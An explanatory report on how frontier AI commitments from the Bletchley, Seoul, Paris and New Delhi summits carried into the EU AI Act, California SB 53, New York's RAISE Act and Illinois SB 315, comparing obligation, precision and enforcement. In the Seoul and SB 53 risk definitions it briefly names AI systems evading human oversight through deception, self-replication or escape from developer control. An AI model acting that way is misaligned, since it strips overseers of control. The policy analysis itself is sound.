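# Which frontier AI risk commitments became law: from summit declarations to national statutes

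## The AI summits and the laws that came after them

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four international summits on artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park in England, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. States and companies made written promises at these meetings, many of them about the most capable AI systems. The promises were soft law, the term lawyers use for declarations, pledges and codes of conduct that no court can enforce. Over roughly the same years, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois enacted hard law on the same systems, enforceable by fines. Those laws now require much of what the companies had promised, some of it in weaker form, but leave out some promises entirely.

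### Basic terms

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the code that runs them. Developers train the model by having it make predictions about a huge body of text or other data while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, so theft of weights comes up repeatedly in both the commitments and the laws.

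Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The three American statutes apply when training takes more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would have to run continuously for about 116 days to reach that threshold. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The Bletchley and Seoul texts describe frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. This wording works in a declaration, but in a statute it would leave companies unsure from one month to the next whether the law covered them. Legislators therefore set a threshold for the number of computing operations used in training, which a developer can estimate before training starts. A fixed threshold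 becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper and methods improve, so California's lawmakers ordered a state department to advise every year on whether to change their definitions.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can help a novice make a pathogen. Red-teaming is more adversarial testing in which people try to make the model misbehave or to break its safeguards. Developers do it with their own staff, outsiders, or both.

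### What governments signed

The United Kingdom convened the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Participating countries agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the opening day, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union as participants. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and held that developers of frontier AI bear a particularly strong responsibility for safety. Their own commitments were looser: to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support an international research network, and develop risk-based policies at home, including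 more transparency from developers, tools for safety testing, and public bodies able to do the work. Each country remained free to take a different approach.

A smaller group, which did not include China, met separately at Bletchley to discuss testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

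Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the declaration along with two companion texts. In the declaration, leaders backed creating or expanding AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test and study advanced models. In an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, they listed steps that these institutes and others "may" take together, such as sharing information about models, building evaluations and monitoring safety incidents.

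A day later, ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed to the third text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which is the most specific text any group of governments produced at the four summits. China did not sign it. The ministers recognised that they had a role in setting up frameworks to manage frontier risks and in promoting credible outside evaluations. They said an AI system could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight through deception or self-replication. They also planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which risks become severe, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit.

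That summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, ended with a statement that contained no such thresholds. The statement deals mostly with access to AI, sustainability, energy and jobs (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Its signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed it, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign (Business Standard, 2025). The United States has the most frontier developers, and the United Kingdom hosted the first summit.

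Both came back for the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which opened on 16 February 2026. ThePrint (2026) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia among the signatories of its closing declaration. Press counts of the signatories differ because some countries signed later than others. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala signed over the next three days, bringing the total to the 91 reported in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

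The New Delhi declaration was by far the broadest agreement of the series, and it contained little that a signatory could violate. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) has a preamble about sharing AI's benefits with all of humanity. *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (Global Government Forum, 2026) lists the declaration's seven themes, which range from skills and social access to science and energy efficiency and include trustworthiness as part of one theme. Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

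### What companies promised

Seven American developers, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had already accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, and eight more companies joined that September. They promised to red-team their models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, let outsiders report flaws, label AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, research societal risks, and apply AI to major social problems. On 30 October 2023, two days before Bletchley, the G7 countries issued the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a set of eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code covers similar practices and adds monitoring for incidents after release. The leaders at Seoul endorsed further work on it.

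The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, went further than either. The British and Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024 with 16 companies as signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China, whose government signed nothing at Seoul. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the update log of the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

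The central promise was that each company would publish a safety framework, its written policy for assessing and reducing severe risks, before the Paris summit. Eight numbered commitments set out what the company would do and what the framework would have to cover. The full wording is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), AGORA being an archive of AI laws and policies. In plain words, each company undertook to:

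1. Assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider evaluations by outside testers and governments, again as appropriate.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models come.
3. Describe how it will find and apply the measures that keep risks within those thresholds, including security for unreleased weights.
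4. Lay down in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep investing in its ability to do all of the above.
6. Hold itself to these commitments, with internal governance, named responsibilities and enough resources.
7. Tell the public how it is carrying them out, except where disclosure would add to the risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should still share the fuller picture with trusted parties such as its home government.
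8. Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models' risks, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to that framework.

The fourth commitment is the one that would seriously constrain a company, but the company itself judges when it applies. The others are loosely worded. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight commitments, and a company could satisfy the eighth, read literally, by explaining that it involves no outsiders. None of the eight covers incident reporting. In a separate paragraph, the companies also affirmed a list of existing good practices that follows the White House commitments almost item by item.

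Companies also made promises at the New Delhi summit, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes two voluntary commitments that Indian and global firms accepted. One concerns data on how people use AI, and the other concerns evaluation across languages and cultures. Neither deals with severe risks, and neither replaces the Seoul commitments.

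### The four laws

EU negotiators settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. The Council of the EU gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, so Seoul cannot have shaped the Act much. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they meet the Act. Its drafters could consult the Seoul commitments and the companies' first safety frameworks. The American statutes all came after the Code.

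| | EU AI Act, with Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Enacted** | 13 June 2024; Code published 10 July 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| **In effect** | Duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
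| **Who is covered** | Providers of general-purpose models; stricter duties for models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations; no revenue test | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Same two tests as California | Same two tests as California |
| **Risk at issue** | Systemic risk: significant impact on the EU market through a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, able to spread at scale | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind | Same definition as California | Same definition as California |
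| **Enforcer** | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and makes rules | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency also receives reports |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

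The California and EU definitions of risk differ more than the table shows. California's definition, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to harm on the stated scale, in one incident, by one of three routes. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form and from lawful activity of the federal government, and it does not treat a fall in share prices as property damage. The EU definition sets no casualty threshold and lists no routes. It can cover slow, diffuse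 harms that California's leaves out, such as damage to fundamental rights across many small uses.

The EU threshold also allows exceptions in both directions. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 operations may argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the line. In the American statutes, the compute threshold alone determines whether a model is covered. However, a start-up that trains a model above 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million has only some duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, and the main civil-penalty clause in all three statutes applies only to large developers.

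For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU penalty is $300 million, while California's is $1 million per violation, though penalties for multiple violations can add up.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act capped fines at $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The 2026 amendment cut those caps to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also replaced a test based on computing costs with California's revenue test for large developers. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the first version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*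 (2026). She signed the revision on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's summary describes fines "starting at" $1 million, but the statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets that figure as a ceiling.

Illinois then copied most of the California text and added to it. The bill passed the state's House by 110 votes to none and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Under the bill, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, failing to get the audit done is itself a violation that carries the penalties above.

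The New York and Illinois statutes expressly bar private citizens from suing over violations. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, California's statute has no express bar, but only the state's Attorney General can seek the civil penalties, and employees who suffer retaliation for raising concerns can bring their own cases. The firm also notes that Connecticut has adopted the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds for its own whistleblower law.

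All of the state laws are vulnerable to federal challenge. President Trump has issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine regards the California and New York statutes as possible prime targets. Under its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply wherever federal law preempts it.

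## What it means for a commitment to survive into law

In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and since January 2026 California has been able to penalise large developers that fail to publish one. These facts alone do not show that the promise became law, because a law can be more binding than a promise but require less of companies, and it can closely resemble a promise that its drafters never read.

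### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates three dimensions along which a rule can be harder or softer. Obligation is how strongly a rule legally binds the people or states it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously it defines what they must, may or must not do. Delegation is how much authority third parties such as courts and agencies have to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and sometimes add to it. Each dimension can vary independently.

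Under this scheme, a rule counts as hard law if obligation and delegation are high, even if precision is not. Precision matters least because courts can supply it later. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, is vague, and judges have spent well over a century working out what it forbids. By contrast, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East-West agreement on security and human rights, was moderately precise, but its signatories made it explicitly non-binding and gave outside bodies little authority over it.

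The Seoul commitments resemble the Helsinki Final Act. The companies set themselves a deadline and a list of contents, which is more than most declarations contain, though much of the wording is loose. They accepted no legal obligation. They delegated almost nothing, since each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

California's SB 53 is high on obligation and delegation. The Attorney General can sue, and courts can impose penalties. Its precision is uneven. The 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident leaves little to interpret. But *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) also requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, with wide freedom over what to put under each. The law therefore keeps much of the vagueness of the Seoul text but adds penalties. The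 EU's Code of Practice contains detailed measures and no company has to sign it, but signatories use it to satisfy the Commission, which can fine them under the AI Act.

Legislators can also make soft law binding by referring to it in a statute. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal guidance document as a substitute for the state's own incident reporting rules, provided the guidance is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses to follow the guidance instead of the state rules, and then fails to meet it, violates California law even if the guidance had no legal force of its own.

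Abbott and colleagues deliberately left out of their definition whether people obey a rule and how much it demands of them. They point out that a declaration that binds nobody could have exactly the same content as a statute. For the summit commitments, it matters more that the content can change, because legislators can make a demanding promise binding while removing most of what made it demanding.

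### Four outcomes and three degrees of fidelity

A summit commitment can have one of four outcomes in a jurisdiction: legislators write it into a statute, officials or expert drafters write it into a code or a regulator's guidance, the government makes it part of its AI institute's mandate, or nothing happens. A commitment has survived if its substance appears in a statute, code, guidance or mandate, whether or not the summit caused that. The outcome often varies by jurisdiction. Illinois, for instance, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor, but California does not.

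A commitment is kept if the law requires at least as much of the same people. It is weakened if the law requires less, for example by covering fewer companies or by requiring a developer only to describe a practice it had promised to carry out. It is reversed if law or official policy now works against it, for example if a government promised to test models and then forbade its institute to do so. Repeal alone counts as "nothing" rather than reversal, because a government that repeals a testing rule but leaves everyone free to test is back where it started.

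Assigning these labels takes judgement. In the seventh Seoul commitment, the companies promised public transparency but allowed themselves to withhold commercial secrets when disclosure would harm them out of proportion to the benefit to society. SB 53 lets a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, without having to weigh them against the public's interest. But it also adds two duties that the companies did not promise at Seoul. A developer that redacts must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the full version for five years. "Weakened" fits the test for withholding secrets, but "kept" seems fairer for the commitment as a whole, because a company can no longer conceal that it is withholding something.

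### Likeness and descent

A law may match a summit promise without having come from it. President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. In it, he told the Secretary of Homeland Security to evaluate whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Federal Register, 2023). The secretary was to consult AI laboratories and outside evaluators and then recommend how to regulate such models, including by requiring safety evaluations. At Bletchley, governments named biotechnology and cybersecurity as particular concerns and called for evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing. The order cannot have implemented the Bletchley Declaration, despite the overlap, because it came first. The same problem arises with the EU AI Act and the Seoul summit, since negotiators had settled the Act's main terms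 five months before that summit.

The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI also contained the threshold of 10^26 operations. The order is now defunct, but its threshold is law in California, New York and Illinois. Most American state bills still use it as their reference point, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. None of the declarations or commitments from the four summits contains such a number.

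Dates can rule out the possibility that a law came from a promise. Showing that it did would take a citation of the promise in the law or its official record, wording too specific to be a coincidence, or testimony from the people who drafted the law.

The wording alone shows that the Seoul commitments took their list of existing good practices from the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). All eight items appear there in the same order. In both texts, companies commit to fund "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", a phrase that two sets of drafters are unlikely to have written independently.

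The Seoul list was copied from the White House commitments, but with some of the content removed. At the White House, the companies had agreed to work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. In the Seoul version, they agreed only to "work toward information sharing", without specifying what they would share or with whom. The references to bias and discrimination were also dropped. A commitment can therefore lose content when it is copied into a later text, even when both texts are voluntary and ten months apart.

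The companies at the White House had also expected law to take over eventually, and intended their commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

SB 53 is a harder case. In its opening findings, the legislature wrote that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" the creation, use and publication of safety frameworks as an industry best practice. It made reporting mandatory because not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. Lawmakers are rarely this explicit about turning a voluntary practice into a duty.

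But the findings cite the practice of companies. They credit a California working group, its report on frontier AI policy and testimony at legislative hearings, and do not mention any summit. Seoul cannot have produced all of that practice. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that one aim of the Bletchley summit was to give leading companies a venue to present and improve their safety frameworks. Some frameworks therefore existed, at least in outline, half a year before Seoul. Seoul added a deadline, a common list of what the frameworks should contain, and more companies.

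The wording of SB 53 also leaves open whether its drafters drew on the Seoul commitments. One of its ten subjects is how a developer secures "unreleased model weights", a phrase that also appears in both the Seoul and White House texts. This suggests that the drafters knew documents of this kind, but it doesn't show which one they used, and by 2025 the phrase was common in the industry. Testimony from a legislator or staff member who recalled working from the Seoul text would be better evidence. CSIS provides less direct evidence, reporting that the same experts and companies took part in several of these processes, so that laws and pledges evolved together. On this evidence, SB 53's framework duty came from company practice, and the Seoul commitments probably contributed, though this is unproven.

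### How the wording changed from Bletchley to New Delhi

The summit texts can also be compared with one another, apart from the question of whether any law descends from them. The UK Government, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, AGORA, the Prime Minister of Canada and the Embassy of India, Belgrade have together published all the main texts in full. Three features are easy to code: the firmest verb the signatories used about frontier risk, who was supposed to act, and the most specific action anyone committed to.

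| | Firmest verbs on frontier risk | Who is to act | Most precise undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Declaration**, November 2023 | "resolve", for cooperation and research; "encourage", for developers' transparency | Governments; developers only by encouragement | Support for a research network, with no date or budget |
| **Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent**, May 2024 | "support", for AI institutes; "intend to", for coordinating their work | Governments and their institutes | A list of joint steps that they "may" take |
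| **Seoul Ministerial Statement**, May 2024 | "resolve", for joint reports on risk; "plan to", for thresholds | Governments, with companies and researchers | Proposals on severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
| **Seoul commitments**, May 2024 | "will"; "commit not to" | The companies that signed | A published safety framework with listed contents before the Paris summit |
| **Paris statement**, February 2025 | "note" | Nobody | None |
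| **New Delhi declaration**, February 2026 | None on frontier risk; "recognize", for the security of AI systems in general | Nobody | None |

In the Bletchley declaration, governments used "resolve" four times, always about cooperation, research or dialogue among themselves. They only encouraged developers to be open about "their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". Six months later, companies undertook to publish plans of roughly this kind, and in 2025 California's legislators made this a legal duty, using the word "shall". Although the passage on developers' plans was among the softer ones in the declaration, its substance is among the easiest to find in later law.

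The ministers at Seoul were more specific than the leaders at Bletchley but hardly firmer. They wrote "we are committed" four times, all in the parts of their statement on innovation and inclusivity. In the part on safety, they recognised, affirmed, encouraged and planned. On thresholds, they said they "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before Paris. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the press release that closed the summit, described countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", which is a much stronger claim. Anyone relying on the press release would conclude that governments broke an agreement at Paris, when strictly they fell short of an ambition.

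At the Paris summit, governments dropped their earlier language on frontier risk. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* (2025) went further and reported that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents, although the final statement uses the word "safety" four times, once in the name of the Bletchley summit. The word "risks" occurs once, in a promise that signatories will "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". That "will" is firmer than anything the ministers at Seoul had written about thresholds, so a comparison of verbs alone would record Paris as an advance, even though the promise concerns information integrity and not frontier risk.

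It is less clear why the frontier risks dropped out. RUSI's commentary cites a report in the *Times* that the United States had insisted on no mention of existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final statement mentions the environment and the United Nations, and the United States did not sign it. The statement does not mention existential risk, but the organisers may have left it out without US pressure. Ó hÉigeartaigh recounts that delegates heard it dismissed as science fiction from the opening address onwards.

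The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) correctly reported that the New Delhi declaration contained neither "risk" nor "safety". The Bletchley Declaration, which is about a third longer, contains "risk" or "risks" 17 times and "safety" 12 times, excluding its title. The New Delhi text contains "voluntary" ten times. Its participants "take note" of something six times, "recognize" something six times, and write "we will" once, about working to foster shared understanding.

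CEPA slightly misquotes the one sentence in the declaration that comes near the subject. In CEPA's version, "potential security aspects remain important". The participants made the weaker statement that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects" was important.

The two words were already missing from a nearly identical draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which the Council's secretariat sent to member states' delegations nine days before the participants adopted the text. They were therefore not dropped in last-minute bargaining. That draft had already been revised, so earlier versions may have differed.

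In Abbott and colleagues' terms, obligation never changed, because none of these texts was binding. Precision on frontier risk rose between Bletchley and Seoul and then fell to nothing. Companies used the firmest language in the series, writing "will" and "commit not to" about their own conduct in the same week that governments wrote "plan to" and "intend to" about theirs.

### The CSIS comparison of nine frameworks

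Comparing the summit texts with the laws is harder, because the documents are longer and use different vocabulary. The broadest comparison, by CSIS, covers nine frameworks and events up to June 2026. Six of the frameworks are American state bills: SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, two bills still pending in Michigan and Massachusetts, and California's SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53 that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The other three are the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators.

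Four duties appear in all nine frameworks. A developer must have a safety framework, publish it at least in redacted form, assess its models for dangerous capabilities, and take measures to reduce the risks. Every framework except Anthropic's also includes security measures, such as protecting model weights from theft. Only the Seoul commitments and the final RAISE Act lack whistleblower protections.

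The nine differ more on scope. For example, SB 1047 would have imposed duties on operators of computing clusters as well as developers, and only the EU's code covers societal risks such as large-scale manipulation. According to CSIS, the nine largely agree on how to govern a model but differ on what to govern.

The agreement on four duties is a real finding, but the count of nine out of nine overstates it because the frameworks are not independent. Illinois copied most of California's text, New York amended its act to match California's, and Anthropic wrote its proposal to influence such bills. Counting three families would be more accurate: the Seoul commitments, the European code and the American bills. CSIS also chose documents about frontier safety, so some overlap was inevitable. A table of which duties appear in each framework also doesn't show how much each duty demands. CSIS acknowledges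 this in its discussion, where it describes the American bills as moving toward narrow disclosure requirements and away from substantive obligations.

Some of the study's details on the American laws are wrong:

- It has SB 53 applying from January 2027. The law took effect a year earlier. The first annual reports from California's own agencies are due at the start of 2027, which may be the source of the mistake.
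- It treats SB 53 as covering only developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report critical safety incidents, publish a basic transparency report with each new model, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.
- It describes the American definition of catastrophe as more than 50 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. In SB 53, either is enough, and serious injuries count along with deaths.
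- It expands FLOPs, the unit of the compute thresholds, as operations per second. The thresholds count the total number of operations used in training, however long the training takes.
- Its summary gives the RAISE Act a flat 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while the body of the study adds a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger to life.

None of this undermines the finding about the four duties, but a small developer that relied on the study would be wrong about both whether SB 53 applied to it and from when.

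### What word counts and text matching miss

A search for "safety" can easily mislead when an institution changes its name. Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both changes would count as losses in a word search, regardless of what the institutes went on doing. The New Delhi declaration does contain the word "security", but including that synonym in the search changes little, because the participants named no particular danger, such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

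Companies can also continue a practice after official texts stop mentioning it. According to RUSI, presentations on the companies' safety frameworks at Paris took place away from the summit, in hotels that the participating organisations had hastily booked. Yet CSIS noted at the time that many of the companies that signed at Seoul had met their commitments. The governments' wording was moving away from the commitments as companies put them into practice, and California's legislators cited the companies' conduct seven months later.

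Lists of signatories are also hard to interpret, because they don't show why a government refused to sign. The British government declined to sign the Paris statement because it thought the text didn't adequately address global governance and national security. The American objections reportedly concerned multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment.

Identically worded duties can also cover very different numbers of models, depending on the compute threshold at which they apply. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the data of Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power developers use, included three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, since many developers do not disclose their training compute. On Epoch AI's figures, a duty to assess risks would apply to about six times as many models at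 the EU's threshold of 10^25 as at California's threshold of 10^26.

The Seoul commitments set no compute threshold, and each company judges for itself whether it has a frontier model. A company whose best model is a few months behind the leaders could argue that it has no obligations under the commitments. SB 53 would still cover that company if it used more than 10^26 operations to train the model.

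## Publishing a safety framework

The safety framework is the Seoul commitment that later rules have adopted most fully. All three American statutes require large developers to publish one, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for its signatories to adopt one. The American statutes also make a company liable for violating its own framework, a liability no company had accepted at Seoul.

At Seoul, the companies promised to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit, and the sixth to eighth commitments cover adherence and openness afterwards. In an equally important sentence of the preamble, the companies say that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and that they will publish an update with their reasons when that happens, according to the text in AGORA.

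### How companies kept promises before the law arrived

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful measurement of company behaviour. It scored all 16 signatories, which were the 15 companies from 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as in the original. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

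A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it did what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and Apple came last with four. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If they are right, a high score is weak evidence that the commitments changed a company's behaviour.

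Scores also varied by subject. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. Companies scored lowest on security of model weights, where eleven scored zero and none scored above two points out of three. The paper gives two averages for this subject, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The lower one must be right, because those scores cannot average more than 21%.

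A zero means that a company published no adequate evidence, though only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company with excellent security would score zero on it if it published nothing about it. Other points were easy to earn. Companies that make no image or audio models got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, and all 16 got a point for belonging to a government consortium. The 53% therefore measures what companies had shown in public, and their real conduct could have been better or worse.

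The Seoul promise is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has a framework on its website. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later. Twelve of the 20 had published frameworks by March 2025, a month after the deadline, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The total was still twelve on 9 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025).

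METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists ten of the original 16 signatories as having published a framework, along with two that joined later, Magic and Nvidia. Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax) had not. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

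Some of the twelve companies had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, Anthropic in September 2023 and OpenAI that December. But the number with a published framework rose from a few at the summit to twelve by the month after the deadline, so the deadline probably had some effect. The other eight companies missed it and suffered no penalty.

Publishing a framework does not guarantee its quality. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the criticisms that researchers had made by January 2025. Graders had given the first frameworks low marks. The wording was loose enough for two readers to disagree about whether a model had crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI's policy, for example, depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons of mass destruction. Critics also thought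 that the frameworks covered too few risks, and that outsiders could not check whether a company followed its framework or compare it with another company's.

### The duty in the three statutes and the Code

The American statutes follow the Seoul text closely in places and go beyond it in others. New York's wording comes from the State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act.

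| | Seoul commitments | California SB 53 | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Content** | A framework "focused on severe risks" | How the developer "approaches" ten listed subjects | New York: "in detail", how it "handles" the same ten; Illinois: as California |
| **Following it** | "Adhere" to the commitments | "Implement" and "comply with" the framework | As California |
| **Changing it** | Public update with reasons; no deadline | Review every year; after a material change, new text and justification within 30 days | As California |
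| **Reporting on it** | "Public transparency" on implementation | With each new or substantially modified model, summaries of risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken | As California; Illinois also requires machine-readable summaries |
| **False statements** | No rule | Forbidden if material, unless made in good faith and reasonable | As California |
| **Withheld material** | Fuller detail for home governments and other trusted parties, "as appropriate" | Developer describes and justifies redactions and keeps the full text for five years | As California |

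The words "in detail" in New York's law could matter because they give the state's Attorney General grounds to object to a brief outline, whereas a paragraph on each subject might satisfy California's law. The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules, and the statute suggests that it consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Illinois delays its framework duty until 2028, but this makes little difference because the same developers already have to publish frameworks under California's law.

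New York's legislature also copied California's finding that safety frameworks were already industry practice, so the two findings count as one piece of evidence about where the duty to publish frameworks came from.

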